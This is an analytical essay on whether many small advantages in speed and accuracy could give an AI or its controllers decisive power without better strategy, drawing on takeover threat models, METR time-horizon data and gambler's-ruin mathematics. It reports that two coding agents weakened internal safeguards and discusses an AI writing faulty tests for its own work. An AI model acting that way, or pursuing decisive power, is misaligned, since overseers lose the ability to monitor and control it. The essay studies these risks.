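# Can many small advantages in speed and execution give an AI decisive power without better strategy?

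## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether an AI system, or a group of people using one, could gain control over everyone else. In most accounts, the winner has a better mind, which lets it see further ahead and plan better than its opponents. A less common view is that the winner might not need a better plan than its opponents have.

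Suppose two companies want the same market and have competent, equally good plans. One takes a week to respond to a rival's price change and botches one order in twenty. The other responds in an hour and forty minutes, a hundred times faster, and botches one order in a thousand. Over a year, the slow company has time for about fifty such responses and the fast one for about five thousand. Few people would be surprised if the fast company took the market. It is much less clear that a similar advantage, repeated across many markets, computer networks and battlefields, could give its holder power over everyone.

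The claim is that an AI, or a group using one, could gain decisive power by acting faster, more accurately and in more places at once than its opponents, even if its strategy is no better than a competent human organisation's.

### Execution, tactics and strategic reasoning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It defines planning as "deciding what steps to take, and in what sequence", and execution as "carrying out the steps decided in the plan". Its example is booking a flight. The plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution is doing all of that for every flight on the list. A traveller with a perfect plan can still book the wrong flight by misreading one baggage rule.

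An execution advantage is an edge in carrying out steps already chosen. It can lie in speed, accuracy, endurance, or the number of things done at once. Speed includes both latency and tempo. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. Tempo is the rate at which one side completes full cycles of observing, deciding and acting, compared with its opponent. Low latency does not guarantee a high tempo. For example, a trading program may react to a price within microseconds while its owners rethink what it should trade only once a quarter. The idea of tempo owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described conflict as repeated cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop.

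The usual measure of accuracy over a long stretch of work is horizon length, the number of steps a system can carry out without error at a stated success rate, typically 50%. A system with a horizon length of 100 steps at that rate completes 100 steps without error in about half its attempts.

Sinha and colleagues define planning too broadly for this question, since their definition covers both the next move in a chess game and a country's economic policy. These differ in how soon anyone finds out whether the choice was good. Tactics are choices within a single engagement, trade or intrusion, where feedback comes quickly. Strategic reasoning means choosing aims and long-term courses of action whose worth becomes clear only much later and depends on how others respond.

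Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, draw nearly the same line in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They distinguish short-term AI, whose work people can judge soon after it is finished, from long-term AI, which pursues its own plans over years. They doubt that superhuman skill at long-range planning would be worth much, but their distinction doesn't depend on that doubt. Short-term work can also produce things that last. A bridge has to stand for decades, but designing one counts as short-term work because engineers can test the design for load before anyone builds it.

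Still, the difference between tactics and strategy is one of degree, as chess shows. A combination is a sequence of moves, often beginning with a sacrifice, that leaves the opponent few useful replies. Chess players class combinations as tactics, and Barak and Edelman count winning a game of chess as a short-term goal. Yet their example of strategy too deep for humans to follow is a queen sacrifice justified only by an enormous tree of moves and counter-moves. The sacrifice is like strategy because it looks bad at first, pays off later and depends on the opponent's replies, but it is also like tactics because it all happens within a few hours.

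Software blurs the line between strategy and execution in a different way. A programmer who writes a module to a fixed specification learns whether it works as soon as the tests run. But a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that engineers also need a long-term plan early on to get a program's architecture right, and that this can separate a great engineer from a good one. The objection seems correct, since a poor choice of database can pass every test this month and still cripple the product in three years. A large software project therefore involves both strategy and execution, with no clear point where one becomes the other. Armed forces have long faced a similar difficulty. The American joint definitions reproduced in the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1 Notes* put an "operational level" between tactics and strategy, and distinguish it from tactics by "a broader dimension of time or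 space".

Superior tactics therefore fall between better execution and better strategy. A system that picks better moves within a fight has more than an execution advantage, since it chooses steps as well as carrying them out, but it doesn't necessarily have better strategy. The claim can allow for such a system, though a win that came from better tactical choices is weak evidence about what speed and accuracy can do alone.

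### Equal strategy, or worse

The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker, equal-strategy version, the side with the execution advantage also has adequate strategy, meaning strategy about as good as a competent human organisation's and no better. Execution then only has to tip a balanced contest. In the stronger, worse-strategy version, that side plans less well than its opponents and still wins. This is much harder to achieve, because execution must also make up for mistakes in choosing what to do, and speed can make those mistakes worse by bringing about their bad results sooner. Evidence for the equal-strategy version therefore doesn't settle whether the worse-strategy version is true.

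Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) is the closest earlier statement of the equal-strategy version. Karnofsky sets aside vastly superhuman intelligence and supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities, including planning, come to outnumber people and control more resources. His argument relies more on the number of AI systems than on their speed or accuracy.

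Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lends a little support to the worse-strategy version. Sotala considers an AI with the abilities needed for taking over the world "and only those", and calls these abilities crucial capabilities. Such an AI might be mediocre at much else. The candidates are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and how much skill each would take depends on the state of the world's defences. However, Sotala does not argue that poor strategy would be enough, and strategy may itself be a crucial capability.

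### Three sizes of victory

"Winning" can refer to outcomes of very different sizes. Local dominance is winning reliably within one bounded contest, such as a game, a market or a network. Winning a whole conflict, such as a war, takes more, because the loser of one battle can retreat, find allies or fight somewhere else. The foreword to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Campaigning* (1997) warns that success in combat does not by itself guarantee victory in war.

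Decisive power is greater still. It is enough power to impose an outcome on all others that they cannot reverse. The best-known version is the "decisive strategic advantage" described in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) quotes the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for an AI "to achieve complete world domination". Domination is hard to test for, and later writers have tried to define it more precisely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a condition that is easier to check, which is that the holder can stop all other actors from developing stronger technology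 than its own while its own development continues.

Pimpale also requires a plausible will to use the advantage, so a weapon that kills 99% of humanity might qualify if a terrorist group held it but not if a democracy did. The early Cold War gives this some support. On Pimpale's account, the United States decided against a preventive war even though it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. But "decisive power" here means only the ability, because willingness is a separate question from what speed and accuracy can win.

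The definition also doesn't specify how the holder gained the advantage. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect a decisive strategic advantage usually expect it to come from new weapons and other technologies that advanced AI makes possible. The claim examined here allows for an AI to gain it through many ordinary wins instead.

The ability to cause great harm is different from decisive power. Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage that poses a catastrophic risk to human society, and counts ten million or more deaths as a catastrophe. An actor could have this advantage without ruling anyone. Sotala points out that a person with ordinary human intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war, but that person would be unlikely to end up in charge of what was left.

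An actor would need two processes, stacking and conversion, to turn small edges into decisive power. Stacking means adding or multiplying separate small edges to make a larger one. A trader who makes a slight profit in each of a thousand markets is adding. A developer who doubles both a system's speed and its number of copies is multiplying, and gets four times the work if the work divides cleanly. Conversion means turning a win in one contest into resources or leverage in another, as when trading profits pay for servers or a stolen password gives access to a second network.

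Conversion still requires strategy. The Strategy Bridge's *Tactical and Strategic Interdependence* (2016), an essay on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, explains that victory in combat is the goal of tactics but only a means for strategy, which also determines whether to fight at all. If Clausewitz was right, deciding which wins to seek and how to use them is a strategist's job, however fast the fighting goes. The claim therefore depends on adequate strategy being good enough for conversion.

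### Speed, numbers and quality in Bostrom's account

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a mind far beyond human level could take, which help to show which advantages are at issue. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), which Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

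*From HLAI to Superintelligence*, by the blogger gapomochi, quotes Bostrom's example of speed, a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Adding workers has a different effect from making one worker faster. In Grace's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

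The claim covers advantages in speed, numbers and accuracy, but not in quality of thinking. These are not fully separate, because a planner with a hundred times as long to think can examine more options and may find a better plan. Bostrom also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. Any test of the claim therefore has to hold the quality of the plans fixed, or at least examine how much of the extra speed went into planning.

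Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world, set out in Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014). They are intelligence amplification (the AI's improvement of its own intelligence), strategizing (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Barak and Edelman class hacking, technology research and economic productivity as skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers rather than leaders.

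Bostrom's list of superpowers supports the claim less than it might seem to, because he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and the advantages in question here start out far smaller. Greater ability also doesn't always bring proportionally greater power. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that Bostrom compares a future machine and humans to a man and a mouse, when they might turn out to be more like an elephant and a mouse.

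### Who would hold the advantage, and why it matters

The holder of decisive power might be an AI acting for itself or people directing one, and the difference affects what the AI must be able to do. People who direct an AI bring their own strategy, so the AI only has to execute it. They also slow it down, because if a person has to approve every step, the whole system can go no faster than that person. An AI acting for itself avoids that delay but needs an adequate strategy of its own. Some cases fall in between. Sotala imagines a company whose AI officially only gives advice, but no employee will risk their job by going against that advice because it has never been wrong.

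An execution advantage is relative to opponents, who may have fast machines too. Barak and Edelman argue that the contest to study is between long-term AI and humans assisted by short-term AI, since people will not face such a system with today's tools.

The answer affects how evaluators judge whether a new AI system is dangerous. If decisive power requires superhuman strategy, they can concentrate on long-range planning and treat a mediocre result as reassuring. If adequate strategy is enough, the same result isn't very reassuring. A system could plan no better than a competent firm and still be dangerous because of its horizon length, its latency, the number of copies its owner can run, or the networks and bank accounts it can access.

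## How much does better long-range planning buy?

An AI that plans no better than a competent firm gives up whatever a superhuman planner could have gained. If planning beyond that level brings little, opponents can't gain much by planning better than the AI, and speed and accuracy can decide the contest. But a slower opponent with more foresight could still win if better planning brings a lot.

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that it brings little. Their argument has several steps, and some are stronger than others.

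### Why foresight might run out

In any complicated situation, prediction errors grow as people look further ahead, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere is worth running to predict tomorrow's temperature. For a date next year, it does no better than the average past temperature on that date, which anyone can look up.

Extra skill therefore helps over short and middle horizons, where better data and more computing power improve the forecast, and stops helping once the rule of thumb is just as accurate. Planning depends on prediction, so it has the same limit. Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to face this limit because their success depends on many people and organisations whose behaviour is hard to predict.

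The limit could be severe. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every *d* days. If the error starts at ε and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts *d* × log₂(Δ/ε) days. With a doubling time of two days, making the starting error ten times smaller extends the forecast by about six and a half days, and making it a hundred times smaller extends it by about thirteen. Barak and Edelman think that small differences at the start matter in a similar way in economies and politics, though they don't claim that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

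They conclude that an AI engineer would have a larger edge over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would. They imagine two ways for AI to help run a company. An AI adviser recommends decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how each would affect something managers can measure. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks with it for years, so the board has to trust it blindly. They think the adviser is plausible but see little or no evidence that the second kind of strategy would work in the real world.

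Barak and Edelman also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If each action carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of actions. At a 1% risk per action, about 37% of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 actions, but only about one in 23,000 does for 1,000. The problem is easier in chess because a program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which a company can't do with its past decisions.

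### Weather and forecasters

Barak and Edelman support the first step with weather records. Forecasts have become much more accurate as technology has improved, but their accuracy still falls sharply the further ahead they reach. Heavy computation helps most with forecasts of days to weeks. They believe economic forecasting follows a similar pattern.

The records support the general shape of the curve, but they are weaker evidence about where the limit lies, because better tools have pushed it outwards over the decades. Planners can also often make their own future more predictable, whereas weather forecasters can't control the weather. For example, an airline that buys next year's fuel at a fixed price no longer has to forecast its price.

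The essay also cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies people with unusually good forecasting records. He tells forecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer, as well as those so unpredictable that "even fancy statistical models can't beat the dart-throwing chimp", and to focus on the ones in between, where effort helps most. This fits the argument, but it is advice about how people should use limited time, and a better forecaster might be able to answer questions that no human forecaster can.

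### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman look at people who make long-range decisions for a living. If quick processing of information were the key to leading a company or a country, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests of that skill, about three standard deviations above average. They check this using Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scale has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

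| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
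| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Even the heads of large companies score lower on cognitive ability, on average, than doctors, though they earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions need less of that ability. They doubt that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much the job already pays.

I don't think the scores support this very well, and the first reason is selection.

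Boards choose executives for many things besides test scores, including experience, ambition and the ability to persuade people, and each extra requirement lowers the average on the others. Suppose companies picked the most suitable 0.1% of men, and suitability correlated at only 0.25 with test scores. The chosen men would score about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on average, almost exactly the figure for large companies, even though a higher score still makes a man a better candidate. Medical schools, by contrast, select largely on grades, so doctors' high scores may partly reflect the entrance requirements.

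The table contains some evidence for the opposite view. Average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, and the heads of large companies presumably make decisions that affect more people for longer. A comparison among Swedish men also can't show what would happen far outside the human range.

In *AI as strategist*, Gans gives a reason why executives' other skills matter. He uses the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices that provides enough guidance to align other decisions". On this view, a strategist creates value both by choosing well and by getting everyone to work towards the same choice. The second depends on whether people believe the strategist and whether the strategist has the authority to see the choice through. A company might therefore gain little from an AI's better plan if its employees don't trust the AI. This is a theoretical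 result about organisations staffed by people, but an AI that directs copies of itself might have much less trouble getting agreement.

### Other objections to the argument

Slightly better planning can be worth a lot when the stakes are high. If a company would lose a $10 billion investment by choosing badly, planning that raises its chance of success by one percentage point is worth $100 million.

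Major strategic decisions are rare, so luck has few chances to even out, and a small edge in planning helps but doesn't reliably put one side ahead. Suppose each side makes ten such decisions, and one side picks the better of two options 55% of the time while its opponent does so 50% of the time. The better planner will make more good choices than its opponent only about half the time. It will tie about one time in six and fall behind about a third of the time.

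A commenter on Barak and Edelman's blog pointed out that an AI would need to find only one deep strategy that humans couldn't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists to rule out a takeover by strategy. The logic is sound, since long-range planning could help little on average and still help a great deal in rare cases. But the AI would also have to recognise the exceptional strategy in advance, among many plans that looked equally good, using the same poor forecasts.

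Other critics replied that the weather is a poor comparison for wealth and technology. Temperatures keep returning to the same range, but an economy can grow for centuries, so an early lead can last and widen. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about a third larger after 30 years. This argument seems right, so some very long plans are worthwhile. But the plans that exploit growth tend to be simple ones that a competent organisation already knows, such as saving, investing and avoiding ruin.

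Barak and Edelman treat the limits of foresight as a reason to doubt that AI will take over, partly because humans will have AI tools too. But the same limits also support the case that execution could be enough. If nobody can see far ahead, an adequate strategy is close to the best anyone can have, and a slow opponent can't compensate by planning better. Quick correction also becomes more valuable, because a side that can't predict events far in advance can still respond to them soon after they happen.

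### How long a task can AI systems finish?

Whether today's AI systems execute better than they plan is a separate question, and much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, resembles horizon length but counts human working time instead of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for a task that an AI system is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR times people on a set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

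*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to a 40-hour week in less than two years is about a twentyfold increase.

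The trend is better established than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same factor applies to a 40-hour estimate, the true value could be between about 17 and 92 hours. METR (2026) also had few long tasks until recently. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, though its November update added much longer ones.

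Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth in time horizons since o3 has been above this easy range, so the range can't account for that growth.

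A week of programming requires some planning, since the AI has to divide the problem into parts, put them in order and change course when something fails. But it can usually run a test and see the result within minutes, so most of these choices are tactical. A system could have a time horizon of a year on such tasks without ever making a choice whose value depended on how a rival responded. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also acknowledges that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work.

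### Judgement and everyday research

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than checkable work in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

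These results suggest that the models are worse at judgement than at coding. They are weaker evidence about strategic reasoning, because scoring an argument involves no opponent and no years-long plan.

OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by type of research activity. Every type had grown since January, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. However, the records only cover what researchers chose to delegate, and the agents may be capable of more. Measuring by output may also understate how much planning the agents do, since a decision takes far fewer words to write down than a program does.

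The agents needed help with execution too. Among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which carries the subtitle "The jagged frontier", looked at success without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

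| Human time for the task | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents between March and October, so the figures don't isolate improvements in ability. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, they were 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Both jobs are mostly execution, though the second probably involves more design, so these two rates mainly show that execution is still uneven, not that agents execute better than they plan.

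Researchers who did the planning themselves valued coding agents highly, even though the agents executed unevenly. EconoTimes also reports that, in a survey about a hypothetical trade-off, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style estimates greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam gives the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. The figure from inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall but remain very large, at 33 and 41. Some of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, while benchmark designers try to leave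 such tasks out.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Estimates of an AI's execution advantage based on its time horizon are therefore probably too high, at least for now.

### Unfamiliar games and war games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then find a way to reach the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets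 Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

These scores are strong evidence that AI can plan in unfamiliar surroundings. But part of the gain seems to come from better execution. OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of what had happened. A player who remembers the last fifty moves can carry out the same plan more reliably. The games also test tactics more than strategic reasoning, because players learn fairly quickly whether a move has helped.

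War games add opponents who respond. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini various strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and then asked them to discuss the lessons. The results suggested a world in which AI systems trade dozens of moves a day as they look for an advantage. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could slide into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

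Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of scenarios and a few models. It can't show that AI systems are worse strategists than people, who have also entered wars without meaning to. But it illustrates how speed can make a poor strategy worse, which is the main difficulty for the claim that an AI could gain decisive power even with worse strategy.

### Long proofs and long plans

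The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that AI can reason over long stretches. OpenAI announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and the theory of computation. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

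The model therefore made progress on fewer than one problem in ten. That is a remarkable success in mathematics, because people and computers can check the proofs and discard the failures, but a government can't try ten energy policies for twenty years each and keep the one that worked.

Success at long proofs is weak evidence of success at long-range planning, because a proof with thousands of steps can still be easier to learn from than a single strategic decision. Each step of a proof is either valid or not, and no rival changes the problem halfway through. A company that enters a new market may wait five years for a result, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether its strategy, the economy or a competitor's mistake was responsible.

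Mathematics does involve some strategic reasoning. The reader who objected to Barak and Edelman's view of software engineers also mentioned Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. It wasn't obvious that the programme would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Hamilton had to decide what to work on years before anyone could check the result, a decision a model doesn't have to make when someone else has chosen the problem.

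### What has changed since 2022

Several of the essay's statements about AI are now out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances in deep learning had come from other methods. Reinforcement learning has since driven major gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. Barak and Edelman also wrote that the AI of 2022 could not replace human software engineers. By September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

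Their reason for expecting long-range planning to be hard to train has held up better, though it needs a correction. Their calculation counted steps, and AI systems have since learned to complete very long sequences of them. But developers still find reinforcement learning hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. Choosing a new research direction is one example. The main obstacle seems to be the wait for a clear result rather than the number of steps.

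Another of Barak and Edelman's reassurances looks less secure. They considered an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It might write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now to earn easy rewards later. They called this worry unfounded because training rewards each task separately. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This shows that agents can interfere with the checks on them, but not that these two had long-term goals, since an agent might remove a safeguard just to finish the task at hand.

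The essay's central prediction, that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive, fits the evidence so far. Barak and Edelman also predicted a "sweet spot" of middle horizons where AI would be most useful, but they didn't say how long those horizons would be. For checkable software work, the 50% time horizon has already risen from under two hours to about a week.

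## How do small edges add up?

An AI with adequate strategy and slightly better execution would win slightly more contests than it lost. Whether that could ever give it decisive power depends on how those small advantages accumulate. The mathematics is old and mostly simple, and it shows that small edges can produce surprisingly large results, but only under assumptions that real contests often break.

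### Many small bets

Suppose two sides make a series of even-money bets for the same stake, and one side has a 51% chance of winning each bet. After 100 bets, that side is ahead about 54% of the time, level about 8% of the time and behind otherwise. After 10,000 bets, it is ahead about 98% of the time.

Small edges add up because the expected lead grows faster than the effect of luck. If a side wins each bet with probability *p*, its expected lead after *n* bets is *n*(2*p* − 1) stakes, while luck typically moves the result by about √*n* stakes in either direction. At a 51% chance of winning, the expected lead after 100 bets is 2 stakes, while the typical effect of luck is 10. After 10,000 bets, the expected lead is 200 stakes, twice the typical effect of luck.

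A smaller edge needs many more bets. A side that wins 55% of the time needs roughly 400 bets to be about 98% likely to finish ahead, and a side that wins 50.1% of the time needs about a million.

Speed provides the extra bets. The slow company from the earlier example has time for about fifty responses a year, and its fast rival has time for about five thousand. If each response were an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the slow company would end the year ahead about half the time and the fast one about 92% of the time. High-speed trading firms rely on the same effect to profit from win rates barely above half.

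A side can be ahead without being far ahead, though. After 10,000 bets at 51%, the expected lead is only 2% of the total staked. To build a large lead, the side has to reinvest its winnings, and the result then depends heavily on the size of each bet. Its wealth grows fastest if it stakes 2% of what it has each time, as the Kelly criterion recommends. Its median result after 10,000 bets is then about 7.4 times its starting wealth. If it stakes 10% each time with the same edge, its median result after 1,000 bets is a loss of 95%. Deciding how much to risk is closer to strategy than to execution, so even this simple way of accumulating small edges needs adequate strategy.

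### Taking everything

A struggle for control can end when one side runs out of money, soldiers or computers. Mathematicians study this as the gambler's ruin problem. In the version in *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009), a gambler starts with *i* units, wins or loses one unit on each bet, and stops at either *N* units or zero. If *N* is the two sides' combined holdings, a gambler who reaches *N* has taken everything the other side had.

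With a chance *p* of winning each bet and *q* = 1 − *p* of losing it, the chance of taking everything is

(1 − (*q*/*p*)ⁱ) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)ᴺ)

or simply *i*/*N* if the odds are even. The proof looks one bet ahead and finds that each extra unit in hand raises the chance of winning by *q*/*p* times as much as the unit before it did. At 51%, *q*/*p* is about 0.96, so the first few units are worth the most.

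Suppose the two sides hold 100 units between them. A side that starts with 50 units and has a 51% win rate wins all 100 with probability (1 − 0.135) / (1 − 0.018), or about 88%. If it starts with only 10 units, its chance is about 34%, more than three times the 10% it would have at even odds.

These results depend heavily on how much each bet puts at risk. If the total is 1,000 units instead of 100, each bet risks a thousandth of everything, and the edge has many more chances to count:

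| Share of the total that each bet risks | Chance for a side that starts with a tenth | Chance for a side that starts with half |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 88% |
| 1/1,000 | 98% | almost 100% |

A small actor with slightly better execution therefore wants many minor contests, while a larger opponent with worse execution should try to force a few big ones, and it takes strategy to see this.

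Speed also shortens the contest. With 100 units split equally and a 51% win rate, it lasts about 1,900 bets on average. At one bet a week, that takes 37 years, long enough for opponents to notice and respond. At one bet every 100 minutes, it takes a little over four months.

An edge doesn't protect a side that starts with very little. In one of Sigman's examples, a gambler wins 60% of even bets, a far larger edge than 51%, but starts with a single dollar. If he keeps playing indefinitely, he goes broke two times in three, because a few early losses can wipe him out before he has built up any reserve.

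The model also assumes that nobody can stop betting, add money or change the odds. Countries and companies can do all three, so the formula gives the chance of total victory only if the losing side keeps accepting the same bet until it has nothing left.

### Long chains of steps

A side can recover from a lost bet, but many operations fail completely if one step goes wrong. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *H* steps right in a row with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* gives the formula for horizon length that Sinha and colleagues derive:

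*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. Improving from 80% to 90% adds only three or four steps. When accuracy is close to 100%, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer.

The "illusion" in the paper's title is that 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step look almost the same on a short test. Over an operation of 200 steps, a system with 99% accuracy succeeds in about 13% of its attempts, and one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds in about 82%.

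A 50% success rate may be fine for writing software, where a failed attempt costs little. For an operation that gets only one attempt, the useful horizon is much shorter:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues then measured execution by itself. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or recall any facts, because the researchers supplied both the sequence of words and the dictionary.

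Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its attempts. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models kept going longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could mostly do a single step too. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers when the researchers tested these separately. Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

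Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models become more likely to make mistakes when the record of their earlier turns contains mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. When they inserted wrong answers into that record, the model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of wrong answers rose. Making models larger didn't solve the problem, but training them to reason at length before answering did. Qwen3 models that reasoned this way stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

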